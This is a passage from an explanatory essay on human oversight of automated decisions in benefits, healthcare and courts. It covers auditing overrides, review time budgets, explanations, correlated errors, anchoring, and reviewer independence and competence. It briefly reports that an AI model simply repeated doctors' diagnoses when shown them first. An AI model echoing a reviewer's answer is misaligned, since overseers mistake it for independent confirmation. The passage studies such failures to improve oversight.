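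5. The extension lasts as long as the need for treatment, without a new denial a few days later on the same facts.

UnitedHealth denied that NaviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the 1 percent target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to individual patients. A senior manager said physician reviewers are trained to read every document in a case.

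Much of this reply concerns who holds formal authority, which Ross and Herman do not dispute. The documents are good evidence of the target and therefore of pressure on case managers. There is less evidence about the physicians. It comes from internal messages and a few former employees, most of them anonymous, and includes no company-wide figures on how often physicians granted extensions. Lynch and two other former case managers said most of their requests failed. That could mean physicians deferred to the algorithm or judged many requests unjustified. The second explanation is harder to believe for the patients on intravenous antibiotics.

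### What an outsider can check

An auditor can trace a sample of past overrides to their final results. For benefits, this means checking payment records to see whether and when the money arrived, because the review software may record only what the reviewer entered. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard for such records. Its log would store each override with the exact change, the reason for it, later approvals and the final outcome, so that an auditor could replay the case. The proposal is a draft from a company, Brightbeam AI. Even a complete log would not show whether reviewers felt free to disagree.

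A high survival rate for overrides can mislead, because reviewers who expect their superiors to reverse them may override only in the most obvious cases, where the override will stand. The auditor should therefore also find out what happened to the staff who overrode most often, and read the documents that set their performance goals. Ross and Herman found NaviHealth's 1 percent target in such a document, and an auditor could check the Home Office's statement about IPIC in the same way.

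If there are no overrides to trace, the auditor can run a drill. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write and test software, recommends exercises that measure how long it takes to halt a system and whether that is soon enough to prevent the consequence. The auditor can adapt this to individual decisions by having an ordinary reviewer override a fictitious refusal, then checking whether the refusal letter still goes out. Timing the reviewer on one agreement and one override would also show any difference in paperwork.

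Complaint numbers are less useful. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may not object because they fear the consequences or do not know the procedure. It recommends testing whether the procedure is accessible and whether someone new re-examines the case. A lawyer for nursing home patients told Ross and Herman that she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint, so patients who never complained may not have known there was a prediction to dispute.

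To check control over the shortlist, the auditor needs a random sample of the cases that never reached a reviewer. For each case, the organisation should be able to name someone who could have called it up and changed the result. If it cannot, the decision in that case was fully automated.

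## Information and time: what the reviewer can know before deciding

A reviewer with full authority to overturn wrong outputs still has to identify them. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the success of oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the reviewer is and how well the available interventions work. Detectability depends largely on what the reviewer can see and how long they have to look.

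### What a reviewer needs to know

Suppose a housing officer receives an automated refusal like Catherine Taylor's, and the reason is a flag for a criminal record. To judge whether the refusal is right, the officer needs:

1. The underlying evidence, which here means the court record itself and not just the entry "criminal record: yes" in the software's report.
2. Facts the software did not have, such as the applicant's statement that she has never lived in the state where the court sits.
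3. The software's uncertainty. A match on name, date of birth and address is much stronger than a match on name alone, but both may produce the same flag.
4. The software's known weaknesses, such as a tendency to confuse people with common names. One officer rarely sees enough cases to notice this, so whoever monitors the results in bulk has to pass it on.
5. The consequences of each option, for the applicant and for others who need housing.

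How sure a reviewer must be before overriding an output depends on the consequences of each possible outcome. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give illustrative values for a clinic that screens for cancer: 2 for finding a cancer, 1 for correctly clearing a patient, −1 for a false alarm and −10 for a missed cancer. If p is the probability of cancer, a positive diagnosis has an average value of 2p − (1 − p), and a negative one has an average value of (1 − p) − 10p. The positive diagnosis is better whenever p is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. On these values, a radiologist who puts the chance of cancer at 20 percent should override an output of "no cancer", although the output is probably right. A radiologist who sees only the output cannot tell whether the software estimated the chance of cancer at 1 percent or 40 percent.

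### Outside information

Reviewers often get only the score and the data behind it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, uses a simple model that helps explain why this is rarely enough. The software's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts the software lacks, such as signs of remorse, and ε for noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness.

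Without U, the judge has only the software's data and some noise. The judge may still spot an impossible date of birth, or a score that does not follow from the data. But to correct the prediction, the judge would have to weigh the same facts better than a formula that applies the same weights every time. In the laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people who had the same facts as an algorithm were sometimes as accurate and sometimes less accurate. A judge without U will mostly repeat the software's analysis, and will often be wrong when departing from it.

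More information does not guarantee better decisions, because it also brings noise. In the bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues used, a model trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The model could copy only the part of their behaviour that the recorded facts predicted, which suggests that whatever else influenced the judges made their decisions worse on average.

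Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers collected extra facts from the case reports, which helped predict the successful judges' decisions but not the others'. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which are not particularly predictive of misconduct. The sample is small, but the result supports the view that good overrides come from using outside facts well.

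Reviewers often have to talk to someone to get those facts. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied five advisers at Georgia State University who supported 520 students with the help of software that predicted academic risk. The advisers held 5,269 meetings, about ten per student, and logged what they did in each, such as sending a student to career counselling. Five kinds of action were still related to how students fared after the researchers accounted for the data an algorithm could have used.

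By one estimate, about two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted using facts the algorithm lacked. In their notes, the advisers recorded money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances. The test cannot prove expertise, because the same pattern could appear if an action helped whoever received it. The advisers were also choosing what help to offer rather than overriding a verdict.

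### Whether explanations help reviewers find errors

Many systems give the reviewer an explanation of the software's reasoning, such as a list of the most important factors or a paragraph of prose. This adds no outside facts, so it helps the reviewer catch errors only if it exposes a mistake they can recognise.

Early results on explanations were mixed. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, recounts a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, report a more favourable experiment from 2019, in which 4,302 people recruited online classified sentences from radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Naming the words behind the software's prediction improved their accuracy. On sentences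 that people misjudged on their own but the software got right, accuracy rose from 76.4 to 88.9 percent. That gain reflects people's willingness to accept good advice, which is a different skill from catching bad advice.

More recent experiments have used language models. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that 75 percent of the verdicts were right. Explanations reduced the false override rate (f) from 30.1 to 25.4 percent. The catch rate (c) was 40.0 percent without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

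Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Seeing these lowered the catch rate from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. Participants followed the overall verdict more often when the separate ones agreed, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. The most accurate group, which saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts, decided correctly 66.9 percent of the time, less than the 75 percent it would have scored by accepting every overall verdict.

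In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions and did not significantly change accuracy.

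*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8 percent, but made them more confident. In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the help of ChatGPT-5 answers that were right 60 percent of the time. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants rejected it and found the right one in 27.5 percent of cases without an explanation and 47.5 percent with one. When it was right, they accepted it in 62.5 percent of cases without an explanation and 89.2 percent with one.

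The LSAT experiment had only 20 people in each group, and more than half of the errors still got through. But the difference between tasks makes sense, because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an argument against it line by line. A car listing does not contain the car's true value, and a student's record does not contain next term's result.

Lumbroso similarly distinguishes explanations that serve to win approval from those a reader can check. He proposes that every recorded choice should state what would have reversed it. If a benefits refusal says only "income too high", an officer has little to check. An officer who reads "The March payslip shows £2,140, and anything below £1,900 would have qualified" knows which document to open and what to look for.

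People seem to value source documents more than explanations of them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and most often named these as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, which is a reason for caution if the explanation is wrong.

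Doctors' preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them find errors. Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted heatmaps, which colour the suspicious parts of an image, and a confidence level for each finding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for clinicians. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the software had misclassified. Of these six, two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both beneficial designs made doctors compare alternatives, through arguments for and against a diagnosis or through similar past cases.

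One of the stronger studies in that review had 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, and when the heatmap led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31 percent of the time.

Longer explanations can also be difficult to review. In *When the Chain Breaks (2026)*, people who tried to find errors in a language model's step-by-step reasoning complained that it was long, repetitive and hard to follow. Some searched the web to check individual steps, which takes time that many reviewers do not have.

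### How many cases a reviewer can check

When Warren and colleagues piloted their experiment without a time limit, participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's predictions. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim, partly to make the task more realistic. Many reviewers, such as the border guards who averaged 12 seconds per traveller, have much less time. Lumbroso notes that some coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) ask a person to approve commands that nobody could realistically assess in the time available.

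Whether there is enough time is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a benefits officer has 360 minutes a day for reviewing 120 automated decisions, or three minutes each. A competent check takes 12 minutes on average: three to read the file, four to compare it with the original documents and five to telephone the claimant. A case that the officer does not check still takes 20 seconds to open and approve. If the officer checks x cases properly, then:

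12x + (120 − x)/3 = 360

This makes x about 27. The officer can check 27 cases, or 22.5 percent, and must approve the other 93 more or less unread.

Suppose the software is wrong in 12 of the 120 cases and a proper check catches 80 percent of errors. If the officer picks the 27 cases at random, he or she will catch on average 0.225 × 0.8, or 18 percent, of the errors, about two a day. Even a perfect checker could not catch more than 22.5 percent on average.

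The officer could instead spend three minutes on every case. That would be long enough to read each file, but not to open the original documents or call anyone. All 120 claimants would get a review, but each review would be based on the same data the software used.

Checking every case properly would take 1,440 minutes a day, so the organisation would need four officers instead of one. If it uses the software to process more claims with the same staff, the officer can check only a smaller share of them. If the caseload doubles to 240, for example, routine approvals take up more of the day, and the officer has time to check only 24 cases, or 10 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* describes the same problem in software, where AI agents can produce more code without any increase in people's capacity to review it.

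These results depend heavily on the 12-minute figure. An organisation can estimate its own figure by giving experienced reviewers cases with known answers and no time limit, and timing them.

### Choosing which cases to check

*Risk Is Not Review Value (2026)* argues that when a reviewer cannot check everything, priority should depend not only on how likely an output is to be wrong but also on whether review can fix the error, how much the error matters and how much effort the review takes. The outputs most likely to be wrong are therefore not necessarily the ones to check first. One simple way to combine these factors is to multiply the chance of an error by the chance that a check would correct it and by the harm avoided, then divide by the minutes needed. The table applies this to three invented cases.

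| Case | Chance of error | Chance a check corrects it | Harm if it stands | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small late payment | 40% | 80% | £100 | 8 | £4 |
| Refusal of housing aid | 10% | 80% | £6,000 | 12 | £40 |
| Old dispute with no surviving records | 50% | 5% | £6,000 | 30 | £5 |

The housing refusal is the least likely to be wrong, but reviewing it is by far the best use of the officer's time. A more complete calculation would subtract the harm that false overrides cause, and money is a crude measure of the harm of losing a home. The fuller ranking may also have only a modest practical advantage. In the paper's test, ranking by risk alone reduced people's exposure to wrong answers almost as much when reviewers could check 20 percent of outputs.

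Organisations need some estimate of the chance of error, and the machine's own confidence is the easiest one to get and can be useful. Cohen and colleagues used their data on visual puzzles to simulate a policy that accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was high and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The policy was right 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for participants who saw the AI's probabilities and decided every case themselves. It did better because it prevented people from overriding correct answers, but it also corrected fewer of the AI's errors, 31.2 percent instead of 37.5 percent.

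Suppose the benefits officer checks the 27 cases with the lowest confidence, and these contain five of the day's 12 errors. The officer catches four, twice as many as with random selection. The seven errors outside those 27 cases go through unchecked, so even a perfect officer could catch only five of the 12, or 42 percent.

Those seven are unlikely to be a random selection. Software calculates its confidence from the same data as its verdict, so a missing fact may not lower that confidence. The software could be 99 percent confident, and correct, that the claimant missed her deadline, while having no record that she was in hospital. It may be equally confident about an applicant whose file contains someone else's criminal record. Selecting by confidence therefore tends to give the officer cases that are close on the recorded facts, and to withhold those in which outside information would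 reveal a clear mistake.

The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same kind of person. *When Should Humans Step In? (2026)* warns that AI errors are correlated across cases, unlike the idiosyncratic errors of individual people, and that more AI errors go unexamined as the budget for human review shrinks. If the software often confuses people with common names but assigns high confidence to its matches, those people will rarely get a proper check. The officer's results will not reveal the problem either, because they come only from low-confidence cases.

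A confidence figure is also only as trustworthy as the evidence for it. About 95 percent of the outputs to which the software assigns 95 percent confidence should turn out to be right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies of criminal risk tools publish figures on whether confidence matches accuracy in this way.

The officer could reserve five of the 27 daily checks for cases chosen at random from the rest. This would reduce the number of errors caught from 4 a day to about 3.6. Over 20 working days, however, the random checks would catch about six errors that the confidence scores had not flagged, perhaps enough to suggest a common cause. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics (2026)* proposes using such results to shift reviewers' time toward the kinds of task where human checks have shown the AI to be unreliable.

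## Independence: whether the reviewer's judgement is separate from the machine's

A reviewer with authority, information and time can still make the same mistakes as the machine. A second opinion adds protection only if it is right in cases where the first is wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) compares two medical AI models that are both 90 percent accurate. A hospital could not distinguish them by their accuracy scores, even though one fails on exactly the patients its doctors misdiagnose and the other catches the doctors' mistakes.

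### The coincident-failure ratio

The coincident-failure ratio measures how much the machine's mistakes overlap with the reviewer's. It is the rate at which both fail on the same case, divided by the rate expected if their failures were independent, which is the product of their two error rates. A ratio of 1 means that the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means that they coincide more often than they would by chance.

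Suppose the machine errs in 5 percent of cases, and a reviewer who judges the same cases errs in 10 percent. If their errors are independent, both err in 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, of cases. If they err together six times as often as that (a ratio of 6), both err in 3 percent. The table gives the results for 10,000 decisions with two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a benefit.

| | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 6 |
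|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 500 | 500 |
| Reviewer's errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases both get wrong | 50 | 300 |
| Machine's errors that the reviewer gets right | 450 | 200 |
| Disagreements | 1,400 | 900 |

The reviewer is equally accurate in both columns, but can catch 90 percent of the machine's errors in one and only 40 percent in the other. The reviewer also disagrees with the machine less often when the ratio is 6, so the weaker check would look smoother.

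Only the cases that both the reviewer and the machine get wrong are certain to end in a wrong decision. When only one of them is wrong, the outcome depends on whose judgement is followed. If the reviewer's judgement were always followed, the final decisions would contain all 1,000 of the reviewer's errors, twice as many as the machine makes alone.

The machine and the reviewer can fail on the same cases even if the reviewer never sees the machine's answer, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one case in ten is hard. The machine errs in 32 percent of the hard cases and 2 percent of the rest, and the reviewer errs in 55 percent and 5 percent. Their overall error rates are then 5 and 10 percent, but both fail in 1.85 percent of cases, which is 3.7 times the 0.5 percent expected if their errors were independent.

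Knight and Leveson found this problem in software in 1986, when they ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. More encouragingly, Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on 2,133 written medical cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other.

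Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure for themselves how much their doctors' errors overlap with a model's before adopting it. Doctors would record a diagnosis without seeing the model's, and the hospital would score both against an agreed answer. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, the doctors err in 9.5 percent, the model in 7.5 percent and both in 1.5 percent, which is 2.1 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They suggest rejecting a model if this ratio is above, for example, 1.2. Showing that the ratio is below that limit takes a great deal of data. At these error rates, doctors and a model with independent errors would pass the test in only 3 percent of 1,000-case audits and 60 percent of 20,000-case audits. A small organisation may therefore be able to detect a severe overlap but will rarely be able to prove independence.

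*Builder, Defender, Breaker* estimates the ratio another way, by dividing the share of the machine's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share they miss of errors that someone else has planted. This is a good way to find shared blind spots, but it does not detect deference, because a reviewer who approves everything misses all the errors of both kinds and so gets a ratio of 1. To detect deference, an organisation has to know what its reviewers would have decided without seeing the machine's output.

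### How the machine's answer affects the reviewer

Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement independently of a system from people who rely on the system to form it. A radiologist who studies the scan and the patient's history can disagree with the software's reading, but a benefits officer who knows a claimant only from the software's summary has little basis for disagreeing with it.

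Seeing the machine's answer affects reviewers even when they have the evidence in front of them. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to start from a figure or verdict one has been shown and adjust it too little, which can happen even when the reviewer reads the whole file. Another is automation bias, in which the reviewer relies on the output and may not read the file properly. The two are hard to distinguish in experiments that record only the final answer.

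*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured anchoring in pathologists, who made one estimate from a tissue image alone and a second with an AI's estimate in view. The weight they gave the AI's estimate is the distance they moved toward it, divided by the distance between it and their first estimate. A pathologist who moves from 40 to 50 percent after seeing an AI estimate of 60 percent has given it a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, which would be sensible if both estimates were equally reliable. However, the pathologists moved toward the AI's estimate whether doing so made their own better or worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

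*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that when an AI wrongly advised against a good treatment plan, the share of participants' decisions that favoured such plans fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent. The size of the shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and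 45.5 percent.

A gap like this can appear even when the advice did not mislead people. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5 percent of the time when a support tool was right and 40.0 percent when it was wrong, but the tool may have failed mostly on children who were hard to diagnose anyway. This explanation is less likely for the mammograms, because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. A 2026 randomised trial cited by Amoei and colleagues also suggests that wrong advice can mislead people. Doctors who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in how to use AI.

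Advice also makes people less willing to admit they are unsure. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants gave no answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7 percent. This matters for review because a reviewer who says "I don't know" can pass the case to someone with time to investigate it.

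Reviewers may also share the machine's biases. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Green and Chen on predictions of reoffending. People followed the algorithm more when it rated black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. If such a rating is wrong, a reviewer who shares the bias is unlikely to correct it.

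A machine's assessment does not always influence the person who sees it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. But these doctors also saw the patients themselves, and most people who review automated decisions do not see the person the decision is about.

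### Learning the machine's mistakes

Reviewers can keep making a machine's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 199 people to classify images of imaginary tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. About half of them saw labels from a supposed AI. The labels were correct for 50 of the 60 images but wrong for the other ten, which had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones. People who saw the labels misclassified these ten images 35 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who did not.

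The researchers then switched the AI off. People who had used it still misclassified 18 percent of the 40/60 images, compared with 5 percent for the others. Both groups also saw five new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. On average, former AI users classified 2.9 of these in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 for the others. The former users had apparently picked up the AI's bias and were applying it to new cases, though 58 percent of them had noticed that the AI made errors.

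In a further experiment, some people did the task alone before getting the AI's help. They misclassified 7 percent of the 40/60 images when working alone and 37 percent once the labels appeared, even though they already knew how to do the task.

These were short, artificial tasks, but many organisations create similar conditions for much longer. A new benefits officer who learns the job from cases the software has already decided may come to see its mistakes as normal practice. Hiding the software's answer in later cases would not help much, because the officer would reach the same wrong answer unaided. Training cases therefore need answers that someone has worked out without the software.

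The influence can also start with people. Vicente and Matute point out that medical AI often learns from records of doctors' past decisions. If doctors have consistently misdiagnosed patients with a certain feature, the model will learn the same mistake, and a doctor who makes it too will confirm the model's diagnosis.

### Judging before seeing the answer

The best-known remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 by asking people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Agudo and colleagues report that people who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion from the AI did better than people who saw it first, although neither group entirely avoided following it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

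Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI also rated the defendants, and was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Of the people who judged the third defendant before seeing the AI's rating, 66 percent were right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the rating first.

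But the advantage mostly disappeared when people who had judged first saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43 percent of them gave the right final answer, compared with 34 percent of the people who saw the AI's rating at the start, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 accepted the AI's wrong rating, while 32 gave the right one and 32 settled on "medium". A larger experiment, with 260 people and nine defendants, also found more accurate first judgements but no improvement in final ones.

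A first judgement therefore protects the person affected only if the organisation uses it. Agudo and colleagues suggest giving disagreements to an outside auditor or a committee, and Amoei and colleagues would send them to a second clinician who judges independently. In the earlier example with a ratio of 1, this would mean a third judgement in 1,400 of 10,000 cases, but the third person would not see the 50 cases that both the machine and the reviewer got wrong.

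Judging a case before seeing the machine's output also takes longer. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some could use the AI from the start, while others had to answer before consulting it. Among those who followed the instructions, a case took 631 seconds in the first group and 723 in the second. At those rates, a reviewer with six hours a day for such cases could finish about 30 instead of 34. The difference would be far greater for a reviewer who now approves most outputs in 20 seconds, because they would have to start reading the files.

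The doctors did not seem to resent the extra work. About 95 percent of those who answered first said they would use the tool in their daily work. However, six participants, all from the group that had to answer first, did not always follow the procedure, for instance by leaving their own answers out of what they gave the AI.

The machine's answer can also depend on the reviewer's. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, according to Amoei and colleagues, the AI repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48 percent of the time when it answered second, and 3 percent of the time when it answered first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. It is safer to run the machine without the reviewer's answer and keep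 both answers hidden until both are final.

A warning about AI error takes little effort and is worth giving, but it does not make a reviewer independent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the tissue task with 175 students. Those who read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 percent of the 40/60 images while using it, compared with 29 percent for those who read nothing about its accuracy. Students who read that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct misclassified 20 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. In a later experiment, people who had a general warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

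### When good advice comes too late

The main objection to blind first judgements is that they make reviewers less likely to accept good advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from what they already think. A reviewer who has committed to a wrong answer may therefore resist the correction. Everett and colleagues found some support for this. Overall scores did not differ significantly, at 85 percent with the AI first and 82 percent with the doctor first. But the doctors who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

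In that trial, the AI alone scored 87 percent and doctors without it scored 75 percent, so doctors could improve just by agreeing with it more often. The trial does not show how well they would have caught the AI's errors.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them on one measure, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its advice too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes letting the AI handle cases in which its confidence is high and showing its advice to doctors only when they are unsure.

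The benefit of having reviewers judge a case before seeing the machine's answer depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose that reviewers who see the answer first catch 40 percent of the machine's errors and wrongly override 2 percent of its correct outputs, while reviewers who judge first catch 70 percent and wrongly override 6 percent. If the machine errs in 5 percent of cases, the final error rate is 4.9 percent when reviewers see the answer first and 7.2 percent when they judge first. If it errs in 20 percent of cases, the rates are 13.6 and 10.8 percent. With these invented figures, judging first reduces total errors only when the machine is wrong in more than about 12 percent of cases.

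The objection is therefore strong when the machine is accurate and the reviewer has the last word. It is weaker when disagreements go to a third person, who can reject the reviewer's mistakes as well as the machine's. An organisation can also use blind judgements on a random sample of cases to find out how independent its reviewers are without slowing down the other cases.

Some kinds of help may give reviewers most of the benefit of machine assistance without telling them what to conclude. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the debtor. The assistant cited the case documents. Its users made 62 percent fewer errors on the balance owed and 48 percent fewer on the debtor's address, and they finished 24 to 34 percent faster. A citation can still send the reviewer to the wrong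 page, but the reviewer can read the page and disagree.

Another option is to have the machine check the person's work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help for specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The AI helped most as a quality-control step after the specialist had marked the recording, although some specialists still accepted its false alarms.

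### Independence from the people who build or run the system

Reviewers may also lack independence because of who employs them. If a manager chose the software and promised it would save money, every override by the manager's staff is evidence against that choice. NaviHealth's case managers worked for the company that ran the algorithm, and that company set the target for staying close to the algorithm's predictions.

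*Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains that IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, requires technical, managerial and financial independence. For a housing authority, this would mean that reviewers use their own methods to assess a case, report to someone who does not run the software, and have a budget that the software's managers cannot cut. An auditor can check most of this from reporting lines, budgets and a register of conflicts of interest.

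Separating reviewers from the people who build and run a system makes it harder for reviewers to learn about its weaknesses, which those people know best. Reviewers need that knowledge, but they can get it without the builders setting reviewers' targets or deciding their promotions.

A reviewer from a separate organisation may still make the same mistakes as the software. An outside reviewer who sees the software's answer first can be anchored by it as easily as an employee can. The two organisations may also use the same AI model, or models trained on much the same data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Goel and colleagues which found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so a better model is not necessarily a better check. A housing authority that pays an outside firm to review its refusals should therefore ask whether the firm's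 staff use AI and, if so, which model.

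## Competence: reviewers who are less accurate than the system

A reviewer who judges independently of the system may still make more mistakes than it does. This is common, because organisations often adopt a system on the grounds that it is more accurate than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. Sterz and colleagues note the irony and say the situation is typical of some areas of medical diagnosis.

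### The break-even condition for overrides

Suppose a decision has two possible answers and all mistakes are equally costly. Without a reviewer, the share of wrong decisions is the machine error rate, e. With a reviewer, it is the missed errors plus the false overrides, or e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, where c is the catch rate and f is the false override rate. The reviewer reduces errors only if this sum is less than e, which simplifies to:

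ec > (1 − e)f

In other words, overrides must correct more decisions than they spoil, so more than half of them must be right.

Review can be clearly substantive and still make decisions worse. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of its errors but also overrides 5 percent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors and the reviewer corrects 30 of them, leaving 20. The reviewer also wrongly overrides an average of 47.5 of the 950 correct outputs, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 67.5. This happens because the reviewer is only 12 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, while there are 19 times as many correct outputs.

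With these values of e and c, the reviewer breaks even at a false override rate of about 3.2 percent. If the system's error rate drops to 1 percent, the break-even rate falls to about 0.6 percent, or one false override in every 165 correct outputs. A reviewer with a false override rate of 3 percent would go from slightly useful to harmful without doing anything differently.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive an equivalent condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They prove that when the machine is more accurate than the person, and the person never rejects an answer on which both agree, the pair outperforms either one alone if and only if this condition is met.

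They then apply the theory to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in five of the studies) and made a final decision. Overrides did more harm than good in the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and more good than harm in the other three. The rates below are calculated from the published counts for four of the seven studies.

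| Study | e | c | f | Break-even f | AI alone correct | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries | 20% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% | 80% | 77% |
| Intestinal bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% | 83% | 78% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 73% | 80% |

Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee study does not fit this explanation well. Its radiologists caught two-thirds of the AI's errors, a much larger share than the colorectal lesion specialists caught. But the radiologists also overrode a fifth of the AI's correct answers, and they would have done better to override less.

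### How a weaker reviewer can still add value

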